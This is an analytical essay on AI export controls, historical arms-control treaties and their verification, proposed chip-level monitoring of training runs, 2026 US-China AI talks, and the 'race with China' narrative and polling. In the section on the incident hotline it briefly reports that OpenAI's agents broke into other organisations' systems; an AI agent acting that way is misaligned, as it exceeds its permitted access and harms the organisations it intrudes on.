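In February 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed while carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral. Loral engineers helped investigate the crash, and many members of Congress feared their advice would make Chinese missiles more reliable. Congress responded by moving commercial satellites and their parts to the list of military goods that the State Department licenses. From March 1999 an American company needed an arms licence to export an ordinary television satellite, even to a close ally.

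American companies then lost much of the market. Their share of commercial satellites fell from 83 percent before 1999 to 50 percent by 2008, according to a widely quoted count. Industry figures for all satellite revenue show a smaller fall, from about 63 percent to a little over 40 percent.

The American share may also have fallen for reasons other than the law. The telecommunications boom ended in 2000 and orders collapsed, so a few contracts could change the shares a lot. The euro was weak when the law took effect, which made European satellites cheaper. Boeing's new large satellite had trouble with its solar panels. The American share had also been unusually high in the late 1990s, when American companies were building big fleets of satellites for mobile telephones.

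The American controls must have driven away at least some business, though, because a European manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, went to the trouble of designing satellites without American parts. A slump in orders gives a company no reason to redesign its product around one country's laws. The manufacturer advertised the satellites as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American arms regulations, and China launched several of them from 2005, although some turned out to contain American parts.

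China lost most of its foreign launch customers for several years. There is little public evidence that this slowed its missile development or its space programme, which put its first astronaut into orbit in 2003. In 2007 China launched a communications satellite it had built for Nigeria, but the satellite failed the next year.

In January 2013 Congress gave the president authority to relax the export rules for satellites. In 2014 the government moved most commercial communications satellites and many parts back to the Commerce Control List, but kept the ban on exports to China. American companies could again sell to allies under ordinary rules, 15 years after Congress restricted those sales because of China.

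### Why some embargoes worked better

The satellite law did the least to its target relative to its cost, and the main reason is foreign availability. European companies could already make good satellites, and their governments had not agreed to follow the American rules. CoCom's controls on supercomputers were in a much better position. America and Japan were the only important suppliers, and from 1984 they coordinated their sales. (Encryption software was a worse candidate than satellites, since any competent programmer abroad could write it.)

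Allied agreement matters most when allies can make the product themselves. Kot explains that in the 1990s, American officials who became known as the "Run Faster" coalition argued that controls without allied support would weaken America's own armed forces. The armed forces increasingly depended on commercial technology companies, which would lose sales to foreign competitors while China bought the same goods elsewhere. The problem got worse after 1994 because the arrangement that replaced CoCom was voluntary and named no target countries.

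Rapid technological progress both helps and hurts an embargo. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a country that is five years behind has machines only a tenth as fast, so delaying a rival by a few years is valuable. By contrast, once Britain had a working atomic bomb, the extra years it had needed to build one mattered much less. But rapid progress also makes older products cheap and common, so officials have to keep revising their thresholds or end up restricting things anyone can buy.

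An embargo's effect also depends on the target's industry. The Soviet Union had excellent mathematicians and a strong motive to catch up, but its chip factories were too weak to benefit from the embargo. India did better with far less money because it could buy Western processors on the open market. China today has a large electronics industry and a huge home market, so the Soviet lag in computing is probably a poor guide to how long a similar embargo would hold China back.

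## Arms-control agreements and why they held or failed

If the United States can delay China's AI for only a few years, it has reason to look for limits that both countries would accept. Cutting off a rival is also harder to justify under the necessity condition if that rival would agree to hold back. Governments that feared each other have tried to agree on mutual limits several times in the past century. How well these attempts worked depended largely on how much each side could see of what the other was doing.

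### Battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could hardly afford. Japan's navy was taking close to a third of the national budget. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy, which capped the total tonnage of each navy's battleships and battlecruisers. The treaty allowed Japan 3 tons, and France and Italy 1.67 tons each, for every 5 tons it allowed the United States or Britain. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, many of them half-built, and agreed to start almost no new ones for ten years.

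Japan wanted 7 tons for every 10 American tons. But American codebreakers were reading its diplomats' telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 6, so the American delegates held out for that. In return, America and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, which made it harder for them to attack Japan.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 saved a lot of money. American naval spending fell by about half between 1921 and 1923, and Japan's fell by about half by 1924, though part of the American saving came from winding down after the war. The treaty provided for no inspectors, but battleships were hard to build secretly because they took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch.

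Competition moved to other ships. The treaty capped a cruiser's weight at 10,000 tons but not the number a country could build, so the five navies built dozens close to the limit. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers secretly exceeded it. The treaty also let countries turn a few unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers. Japan turned two into the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

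A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to American, British and Japanese cruisers, destroyers and submarines. But Japanese officers who resented the ratios were gaining influence, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. The limits ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the limits had allowed.

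The limits on battleships lasted almost 15 years, longer than Amodei expects chip controls to hold China back. But the limits did not change what Japan's leaders wanted, and Japan could resume building whenever it chose.

### Who gives up the bomb first

In March 1946, a committee led by two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, proposed an international authority for atomic energy. The committee saw that a plant that makes fuel for reactors can also make material for bombs, so an inspector would have to guess what its owner intended. It therefore proposed that only the authority could mine uranium, enrich it or make plutonium. Any national plant would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized those on its soil would need about a year to make bombs, which would give other countries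 time to respond.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, added two conditions. No member of the Security Council could veto punishments for countries that broke the rules, and America would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy their bombs first and work out the controls afterwards, and it wanted to keep its veto. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union did not consent.

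Each government had proposed the order of steps that was safer for itself. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while America still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, America would have destroyed its bombs and then relied on the promises of a closed country that was secretly trying to build one. Even a completed agreement would have left America ahead, because it would still have known how to make bombs after giving them up.

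Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose study Hatz reviews, attribute the Baruch Plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. They think secrecy could do similar harm in AI, because it prevents officials from discussing a policy properly and makes rivals less willing to trust each other. They also find some hope in how the shock of the bomb made statesmen between 1944 and 1951 seriously consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive, including giving up a nuclear monopoly. That opportunity closed within a few years, and it is not clear that it ever existed on the Soviet side. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan.

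Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whom Hatz also reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Aschenbrenner's plan has much the same problem. America would win first and then offer China a share of the benefits, so China would have to trust the offer to stand when it had nothing left to bargain with.

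### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began to sign in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear material. In exchange, they were offered access to nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons for the time being, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

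India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it tested a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters of nuclear technology then began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. The Soviet Union took part from the start. It wanted fewer nuclear states as much as the United States did, so the two rivals could cooperate on this form of access restriction.

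In March 1963, President Kennedy said that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By 1975, six countries probably had nuclear weapons, and India had tested a nuclear device. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

These numbers do not prove that the treaty worked, because Kennedy may have been too pessimistic. America also promised to defend many of the countries that could have built a bomb, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop trying to build one.

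R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that controls on the supply of nuclear technology do little to explain why more countries haven't built nuclear weapons. He looks mainly at the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that enriches uranium. A simple centrifuge uses technology from the 1960s, and he thinks many developing countries could build one without foreign help. If they haven't, the most likely reason is that their governments did not want a bomb badly enough. Kemp may underestimate how much help some governments need. Libya bought designs and parts for thousands of centrifuges from a Pakistani smuggling network, and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003.

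His objection implies that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear technology was. Most governments did not want what nuclear export controls withheld, but nearly every government wants AI, so limiting its spread depends more on chip controls.

Boudreaux and colleagues offer another reason for the treaty's relative success. They argue that it became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both saw that they would be safer if no other country gained that ability. They doubt that the major powers will make a similar agreement on AI until those powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. By this reasoning, China might help to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but it has no comparable reason to help America keep AI from China.

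### One ban without inspectors and two limits with satellites

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapon but provided no way to check compliance. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. America had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention, then expanded its programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

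In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. Some former Soviet officials later said they had assumed America was cheating too, and without inspections nobody could have shown them otherwise.

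Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would endanger military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

Two other agreements that America and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 did better. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two small sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and later to one. Both had an interest in this limit because a large defence in one country would only have led the other to build more missiles. The second agreement, SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years.

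Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union used their own satellites to check on each other, and each promised not to interfere with the other's. The satellites were good enough to reveal a violation in 1983, when the United States detected a large radar being built near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

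SALT I limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit how many warheads each missile carried, because satellites could not see inside the nose cone. The United States was already fitting three warheads to each of its newest land-based missiles and about ten to each of its newest submarine-launched ones, and the Soviet Union soon began fitting multiple warheads too. Both countries kept to the launcher limits, but each added thousands of strategic warheads during the 1970s.

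### Why governments fear inspectors

Rivals would save money by agreeing to arm less, yet such agreements are rare. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain this in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A government will accept limits only if it can check that its rival is keeping them, but an inspection that reveals enough to prove compliance may also show the inspecting side where to attack.

Suppose America must see at least 60 percent of a rival's weapons sites to be confident of catching a violation, but the rival feels safe only if America sees at most 40 percent. No level of inspection satisfies both countries, so they keep arming, even if neither wants to cheat. If the rival hides its command posts better and can then safely show America 70 percent of its sites, the two can agree on any level of inspection between 60 and 70 percent.

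Coe and Vaynman test this account on the great powers between the world wars, the Cold War, and Iraq after 1991, which make up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had reason to fear the inspectors. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

Their account fits the agreements of 1972 quite well. Satellites were already photographing missile silos, so a treaty that limited silos exposed nothing new. Counting warheads would have meant letting foreign inspectors look inside missiles, which the superpowers did not accept until the end of the Cold War. Even then, the inspected country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing how they were made.

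### Chips, data centres and software

A large AI data centre is easier to see than most weapons because it occupies big buildings, uses as much electricity as a city and gives off heat. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. An inspector could find out by examining the code, the training data and the model itself, but a competitor would like to steal all three. A detailed map of the site would also help anyone who wanted to sabotage it, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten such sabotage. This is a severe form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

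In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to confirm what AI chips had done without taking the model away. (Chinchilla was a language model made by DeepMind.) Each chip would occasionally save an encoded fingerprint of the model it was training, and the company would keep records of the training run. An inspector would later pick some chips at random and, in a data centre that both sides trusted, check that the records produce those fingerprints.

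Inspectors can detect a forbidden training run by checking a small sample of chips. If a company uses 2 percent of its 100,000 chips for the run, and every chip keeps an accurate record, an inspector who examines 150 chips has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that was used. But if the company has moved those 2,000 chips to a building the inspector doesn't know about, examining the rest won't find them. Somebody would have to count chips as they leave the factory and track them afterwards. This is possible for new chips, because few factories make the best ones, but it is harder for the millions that companies have already bought. Each government would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the recording system.

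Software is the hardest part to limit. Copying a model leaves no trace at its source, and satellites can't detect a better training method. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power language models need for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take 1,250 in two years. A treaty that limited only the number of chips would resemble SALT I, because competition would shift to getting more out of each chip.

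Hatz collects other objections to the nuclear comparison. Private companies do most of the work in AI, and experts disagree about the danger far more than they did about the bomb. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest for technologies as widely used as AI, because inspectors struggle to tell military uses from civilian ones and would have to inspect much of the civilian economy to try.

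Even sharing safety methods can expose secrets. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety, which Hatz summarises, finds that simple methods are easy to pass to a rival, but sharing complex ones requires close technical cooperation and a lot of trust. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI systems could help monitor agreements, though each side would first have to trust the monitoring system.

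### Calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed that AI companies take in outside evaluators, the industry coordinate its pace of progress, and governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The evaluators partly address the transparency problem. A company can let in someone who doesn't work for a competitor and who promises to keep its secrets, which might reassure other American companies. But neither Beijing nor Washington has reason to accept the word of an evaluator chosen by a company in the other country. An evaluator can also report that a company is moving fast but can't slow it down, so the other two proposals still need an agreement among competitors.

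Some politicians want to go further. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Her party had just won both houses of Congress, but she was not announcing its policy. President Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that month that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. He also told Fox News that he and President Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules.

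### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House both gave November as the date of the next round.

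The channel could be useful if, for example, an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power grid and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack. OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' systems that summer. But *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the line.

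Chinese negotiators apparently had similar questions. 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that time had been short in September and the two sides had left the details for November. It expected them to discuss how to classify risks, which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what would happen if it didn't. These topics are sensible, but none would limit what either country may build. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary who leads the American side, described exchanges on how to test models before release. His speech contained no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

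Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go beyond a statement by Xi and President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese account said AI should stay under human control but did not mention limits on military systems (Centrum.cz, *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

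Nobody has explained how either government would check that the other was keeping its promise. A human who approves each strike and a human who approves whatever the computer recommends look the same from outside, and the difference may lie in a few lines of code. In this respect, the understanding in Shenzhen resembles the Biological Weapons Convention much more than the ABM Treaty. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, since a weaker state that is falling behind might be tempted to automate its launch decisions. They point out that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system that could partly automate retaliation.

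The next China-US AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). In early December it was still unclear whether the delegates had met that day or what they had agreed.

Other parts of the US-China relationship could interfere with the talks. The United States tightened its rules on chips and rented computing power in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Economist Guo Shan told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had also made safety talks less likely. Hotlines have failed for political reasons before. Beijing suspended one in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan (UA.News, *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*). The two militaries' new working group on crisis communication first met in early November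 2026.

America and China have so far restrained each other more successfully in trade. In September 2025, America extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. Both governments then suspended these measures under a truce, since extended to January 2027. Each government can see at once if the other reinstates its controls and can retaliate within days, whereas a secret training run would take longer to detect.

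## How the race with China is invoked in policy debate, and what the public makes of it

American politicians and executives often present AI policy as a contest with China. Donald Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in August 2026 Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues report.

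Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh were early critics of describing AI development as a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), they warned that such talk could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it discourages cooperation and careful debate about safety. They also thought it might start a real race. Whether they were right depends on whom the language persuades and how governments respond.

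### How an issue becomes an emergency

Researchers usually analyze appeals to the race with China through securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, someone with authority claims that a threat endangers the survival of something people value, such as their country. If an audience accepts the claim, the government can do things that ordinary politics would not have allowed, such as keeping its decisions secret or acting without the legislature. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the threat doesn't have to be real, as long as the speaker is persuasive.

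Each step needs its own evidence. A speech or report is enough to show that somebody made the claim. Votes, polls and records of private conversations can show whether an audience accepted it, and a comparison with the usual procedure can show whether a measure was exceptional. It is much harder to prove that the claim caused the measure, because the government may have had another reason for adopting it. Good evidence of causation would be a draft that officials changed after hearing the claim, or a similar problem that nobody called a threat and the government handled differently.

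### Threats and risks in American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied mainly the claims. They chose 25 texts by American government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and the press. They marked passages with 30 labels, such as "adversary" and "regulation", to distinguish two ways of talking about security. In the language of threat, an enemy endangers the nation's survival, which justifies exceptional action. The language of risk is about conditions that might lead to harm, to which the answer is precaution and better management. They also looked for ordinary politics, in which people weigh one good against another, and found it in two of the texts.

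The contrast is clearest between President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, the body that Eric Schmidt chaired:

| Share of all labels in the document | Biden's order | Commission's report |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 1.60% | 10.67% |
| "Regulation" | 20.32% | 3.34% |

The commission referred to China 696 times. Across all 25 texts, the researchers applied the label "risk" 1,135 times, 66 of them (about 6 percent) together with "regulation". They applied "adversary" 255 times, but only once together with "regulation".

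This may reflect the writers' jobs more than their beliefs. The commission's job was to advise on national security, so it wrote about the armed forces. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make much the same point about institutions. They also noticed that most of the threat language dated from Trump's first term, but thought they had too few examples to draw a conclusion.

Public documents can also be a poor guide to motives. Biden's order seems focused on managing risks at home, but Axios reporters, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote in January 2025 that every private conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China, whatever those officials said in public. Anyone who judged the administration's priorities by the order alone would also have missed its most forceful AI policy, the restrictions on China's access to chips that it had begun a year earlier.

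Emergency language about AI doesn't always involve a rival country. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this "macrosecuritization", because the threat is to all of humanity. They think fear of a rival and fear for humanity can sometimes support the same policy. If Washington made companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, for example, the weights would also be harder for terrorists to steal. But if governments focus mostly on beating each other, they will be less careful and find agreements harder to reach.

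Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a risk to manage, and they note that many proposed rules don't require an emergency. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests. Drug companies and aircraft makers have long faced similar requirements.

### One story, opposite policies

Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), which describes technology companies as power brokers in the race with China. The Transformer article based on their paper follows the race narrative through newspaper advertisements, congressional hearings, lobbying documents and the careers of officials. They found people using it for policies that have little in common, and some that are direct opposites:

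| Policy | Supporters | How China came into the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tighter chip controls | Anthropic, officials under Biden | Whoever builds AGI first may dominate for good, so America must slow China down |
| Freer chip sales | Nvidia, David Sacks | America wins if the world runs on American technology |
| No compulsory safety tests in California | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | The tests would "let China take the lead on AI" |
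| More military spending on AI | The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI | The country that brings AI into war fastest will win |
| Looser copyright rules and faster building of data centres | OpenAI | American AI must prevail over Chinese AI |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its recommendations for the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, and cited it in support of every proposal. The argument is older than current AI technology. In 2018, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that strict rules on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

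Many of these speakers stood to profit. Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as America. His company won a $249 million contract with the Department of Defense in 2022. The department's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them support from the US government and perhaps from other governments.

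If lobbyists cite China for almost every policy, their doing so is weak evidence that a particular policy would help America compete. Suppose a listener thinks there is an even chance that a policy would help. Suppose also that a company lobbying for it would cite China 95 percent of the time if the policy really helped and 90 percent of the time if it didn't. When the company cites China, the listener's estimate should rise from 50 percent to about 51. If Nvidia asked for tighter controls on its own chips, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would lose money if it got them.

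People can use the same premise to argue for opposite policies without the premise being false or anyone being dishonest. Anthropic and Nvidia could both sincerely believe in the race and still disagree about whether a ban on chip sales slows China down or speeds up Huawei. Their agreement about the race can't settle that dispute, so a listener has to look at the evidence on what chip bans do.

People with a stake in a debate can still be right. In the 1950s the American army and navy had a financial reason to play down Soviet missiles, yet their estimates were the closest to the truth. Critics of the race narrative have ties too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which also paid for some of the research centres that the article credits with shaping Biden's chip controls. Yujia He and Richard Heeks's review of writing on the "AI cold war" reports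 a common objection that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities. That objection had become less convincing by 2026, when Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones.

### The argument against regulation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". He doesn't dispute that there is a race, but he argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, rules slow companies down, and a faster country is safer overall.

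Abiri doubts all of this. On the first point, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up lasting protection for a short-lived lead. But someone who believes in a decisive advantage could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, because even a short delay might erase a lead of only a few months.

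His claim that good regulation often helps innovation is harder to assess, since much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, and findings about factory pollution may have little bearing on chatbot testing. The size of the delay matters more than the general principle. If America leads by seven months and a compulsory test holds up each release by two weeks, the test uses up about 7 percent of the lead, and even less if the company keeps working on its next model in the meantime. A licence that took a year would take longer than the entire lead.

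Abiri's last objection is that unregulated companies would spread dangerous abilities to everyone, including America's enemies. This nonproliferation argument is compatible with wanting to stay ahead of China.

### How often the argument works

Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal can get through if its supporters link it to China. Paul Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that the idea of a race had taken hold among policymakers and most think tanks.

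The China argument has had more mixed results in legislatures. California lawmakers heard warnings that SB 1047, an AI safety-testing bill, would hand China the lead, but they passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost without considering how people used them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, whose supporters warned of losing the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. The public and many legislators can accept that China is a serious competitor and still reject a policy proposed in response.

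The argument seems to work better with presidents, who can act alone, but even with them it is hard to tell how much it matters. On 21 May 2026, Trump was about to sign an order that Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes as setting up a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government before release. He called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. According to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026), he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

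There are at least two other explanations. Some of the sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives expected at the ceremony couldn't come. PYMNTS cites reports that allies of the president and prominent technology leaders had questioned parts of the order. Trump may have feared for America's lead, wanted a better audience, given in to lobbying, or all three. We can't tell which from his words alone. Three weeks later, his government barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, which interfered with an American company far more than voluntary sharing would have.

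The chip controls of October 2022 are somewhat better evidence that the race argument influenced policy. Transformer reports that WIRED traced them to a few officials, including Jason Matheny, who had served on the national security commission, and Tarun Chhabra. If the officials who wrote the controls already believed the race argument, it probably shaped the controls. That wouldn't show that company advertising also shaped them, or that other officials would have left China's chip supply alone.

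### "Super Intelligence"

Since September 2026 the US government has also had a new name for AI, "Super Intelligence". At an AI summit in July 2025, Trump said he couldn't stand the word "artificial" and suggested "genius", according to The Daily Beast's *Now Trump Wants to Rename Artificial Intelligence to This*. On 21 September 2026 he wrote of "AI or, SI (SUPER INTELLIGENCE)" in a social media post arguing against slowing the technology down. He announced the change at the United Nations the next day, according to Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*.

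An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" wherever the law permits. The order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives these terms the same meaning "artificial intelligence" already had in American law, so they include spam filters. Researchers, by contrast, have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for machines that do not yet exist.

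The order justified the new name by what the technology can do and didn't present it as a response to China. Still, the name makes present-day AI sound like the machine that believers in a decisive advantage expect. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called the name "just marketing" that suits developers. The name may also mislead researchers who count words in policy documents, because they will find a jump in American references to superintelligence after September 2026 even if officials are no more worried about it than before.

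The race narrative appears in the work of the government's new Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, one of its leaders, presents winning as a safety measure. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, he told the Wall Street Journal that failing to be first would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from America's adversaries.

At the end of September, Trump claimed that President Xi seemed to prefer the new name too. Xi had not publicly commented on it, and the Greek news site Reporter, drawing on the Associated Press, noted that his interpreters kept using the ordinary Chinese term.

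### How Chinese officials describe the competition

In a 2025 passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the stronger forms of the race narrative came almost exclusively from the West. He thought the real race to AGI was mostly between American companies.

In its 2017 AI plan, China's State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted China to "firmly seize the strategic initiative", according to *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The council also linked AI to protecting national security and complained that China lacked high-end chips. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued that Beijing used the language of security to mobilise local governments, companies and the public behind its plans. American contractors used similar language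 to win budgets.

China's 2017 plan to lead the AI industry by 2030 resembles an ambitious industrial policy, as do its later plans. Wanting to lead an industry is different from believing that one laboratory will win a race and decide the future. When Chinese leaders speak to foreigners, they tend to complain about exclusion. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China objected to countries forming exclusive groups to hold back others' AI. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI might become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

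This language also serves China's interests. China can't buy the best chips, so it has good reason to call for open access, and it would do so whether or not it was racing.

American rhetoric may still affect the debate inside China. In July 2025, the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the claim that America is in a race for "global dominance". Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, where a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. A single remark is weak evidence, but it fits what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had feared.

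The rhetoric has not prevented talks with China, though. Scott Bessent, who now leads the American side, wrote in the spring of 2026 that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Politicians who invoke the race often say or imply that the public supports them. Surveys bear this out only in part, and the answers depend heavily on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) and Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked about leadership without mentioning any tradeoff. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) describes a Change Research poll that asked voters to choose between safety rules and the lead over China.

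| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, spring 2025, 2,000 adults | How important is it for the US to lead the world in AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest)? | 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
| RAND, same survey | How concerned would you be if China became the leader, from 0 to 10? | 38% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or more |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | Extremely or very: 43%. Somewhat: 34%. Not too or not at all: 22% |
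| Swartz, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Would you prefer stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China? | Most preferred stricter rules |

RAND concluded that Americans gave a "resounding yes" to the idea that the country must win. Pew's results support that conclusion if we count the 77 percent who called leadership at least somewhat important, but fewer than half gave the strongest answers. Neither survey measured what people would give up to stay ahead.

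Change Research did ask voters to make a trade-off, and most chose safety. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned the risk of losing America's lead. Yet in March 2025 the same company had found that majorities in both parties wanted to keep that lead and slow China's AI. Voters apparently want both safety and the lead, so a politician can truthfully cite them in support of chip controls and safety rules at home, but it is harder to cite them in support of scrapping those rules.

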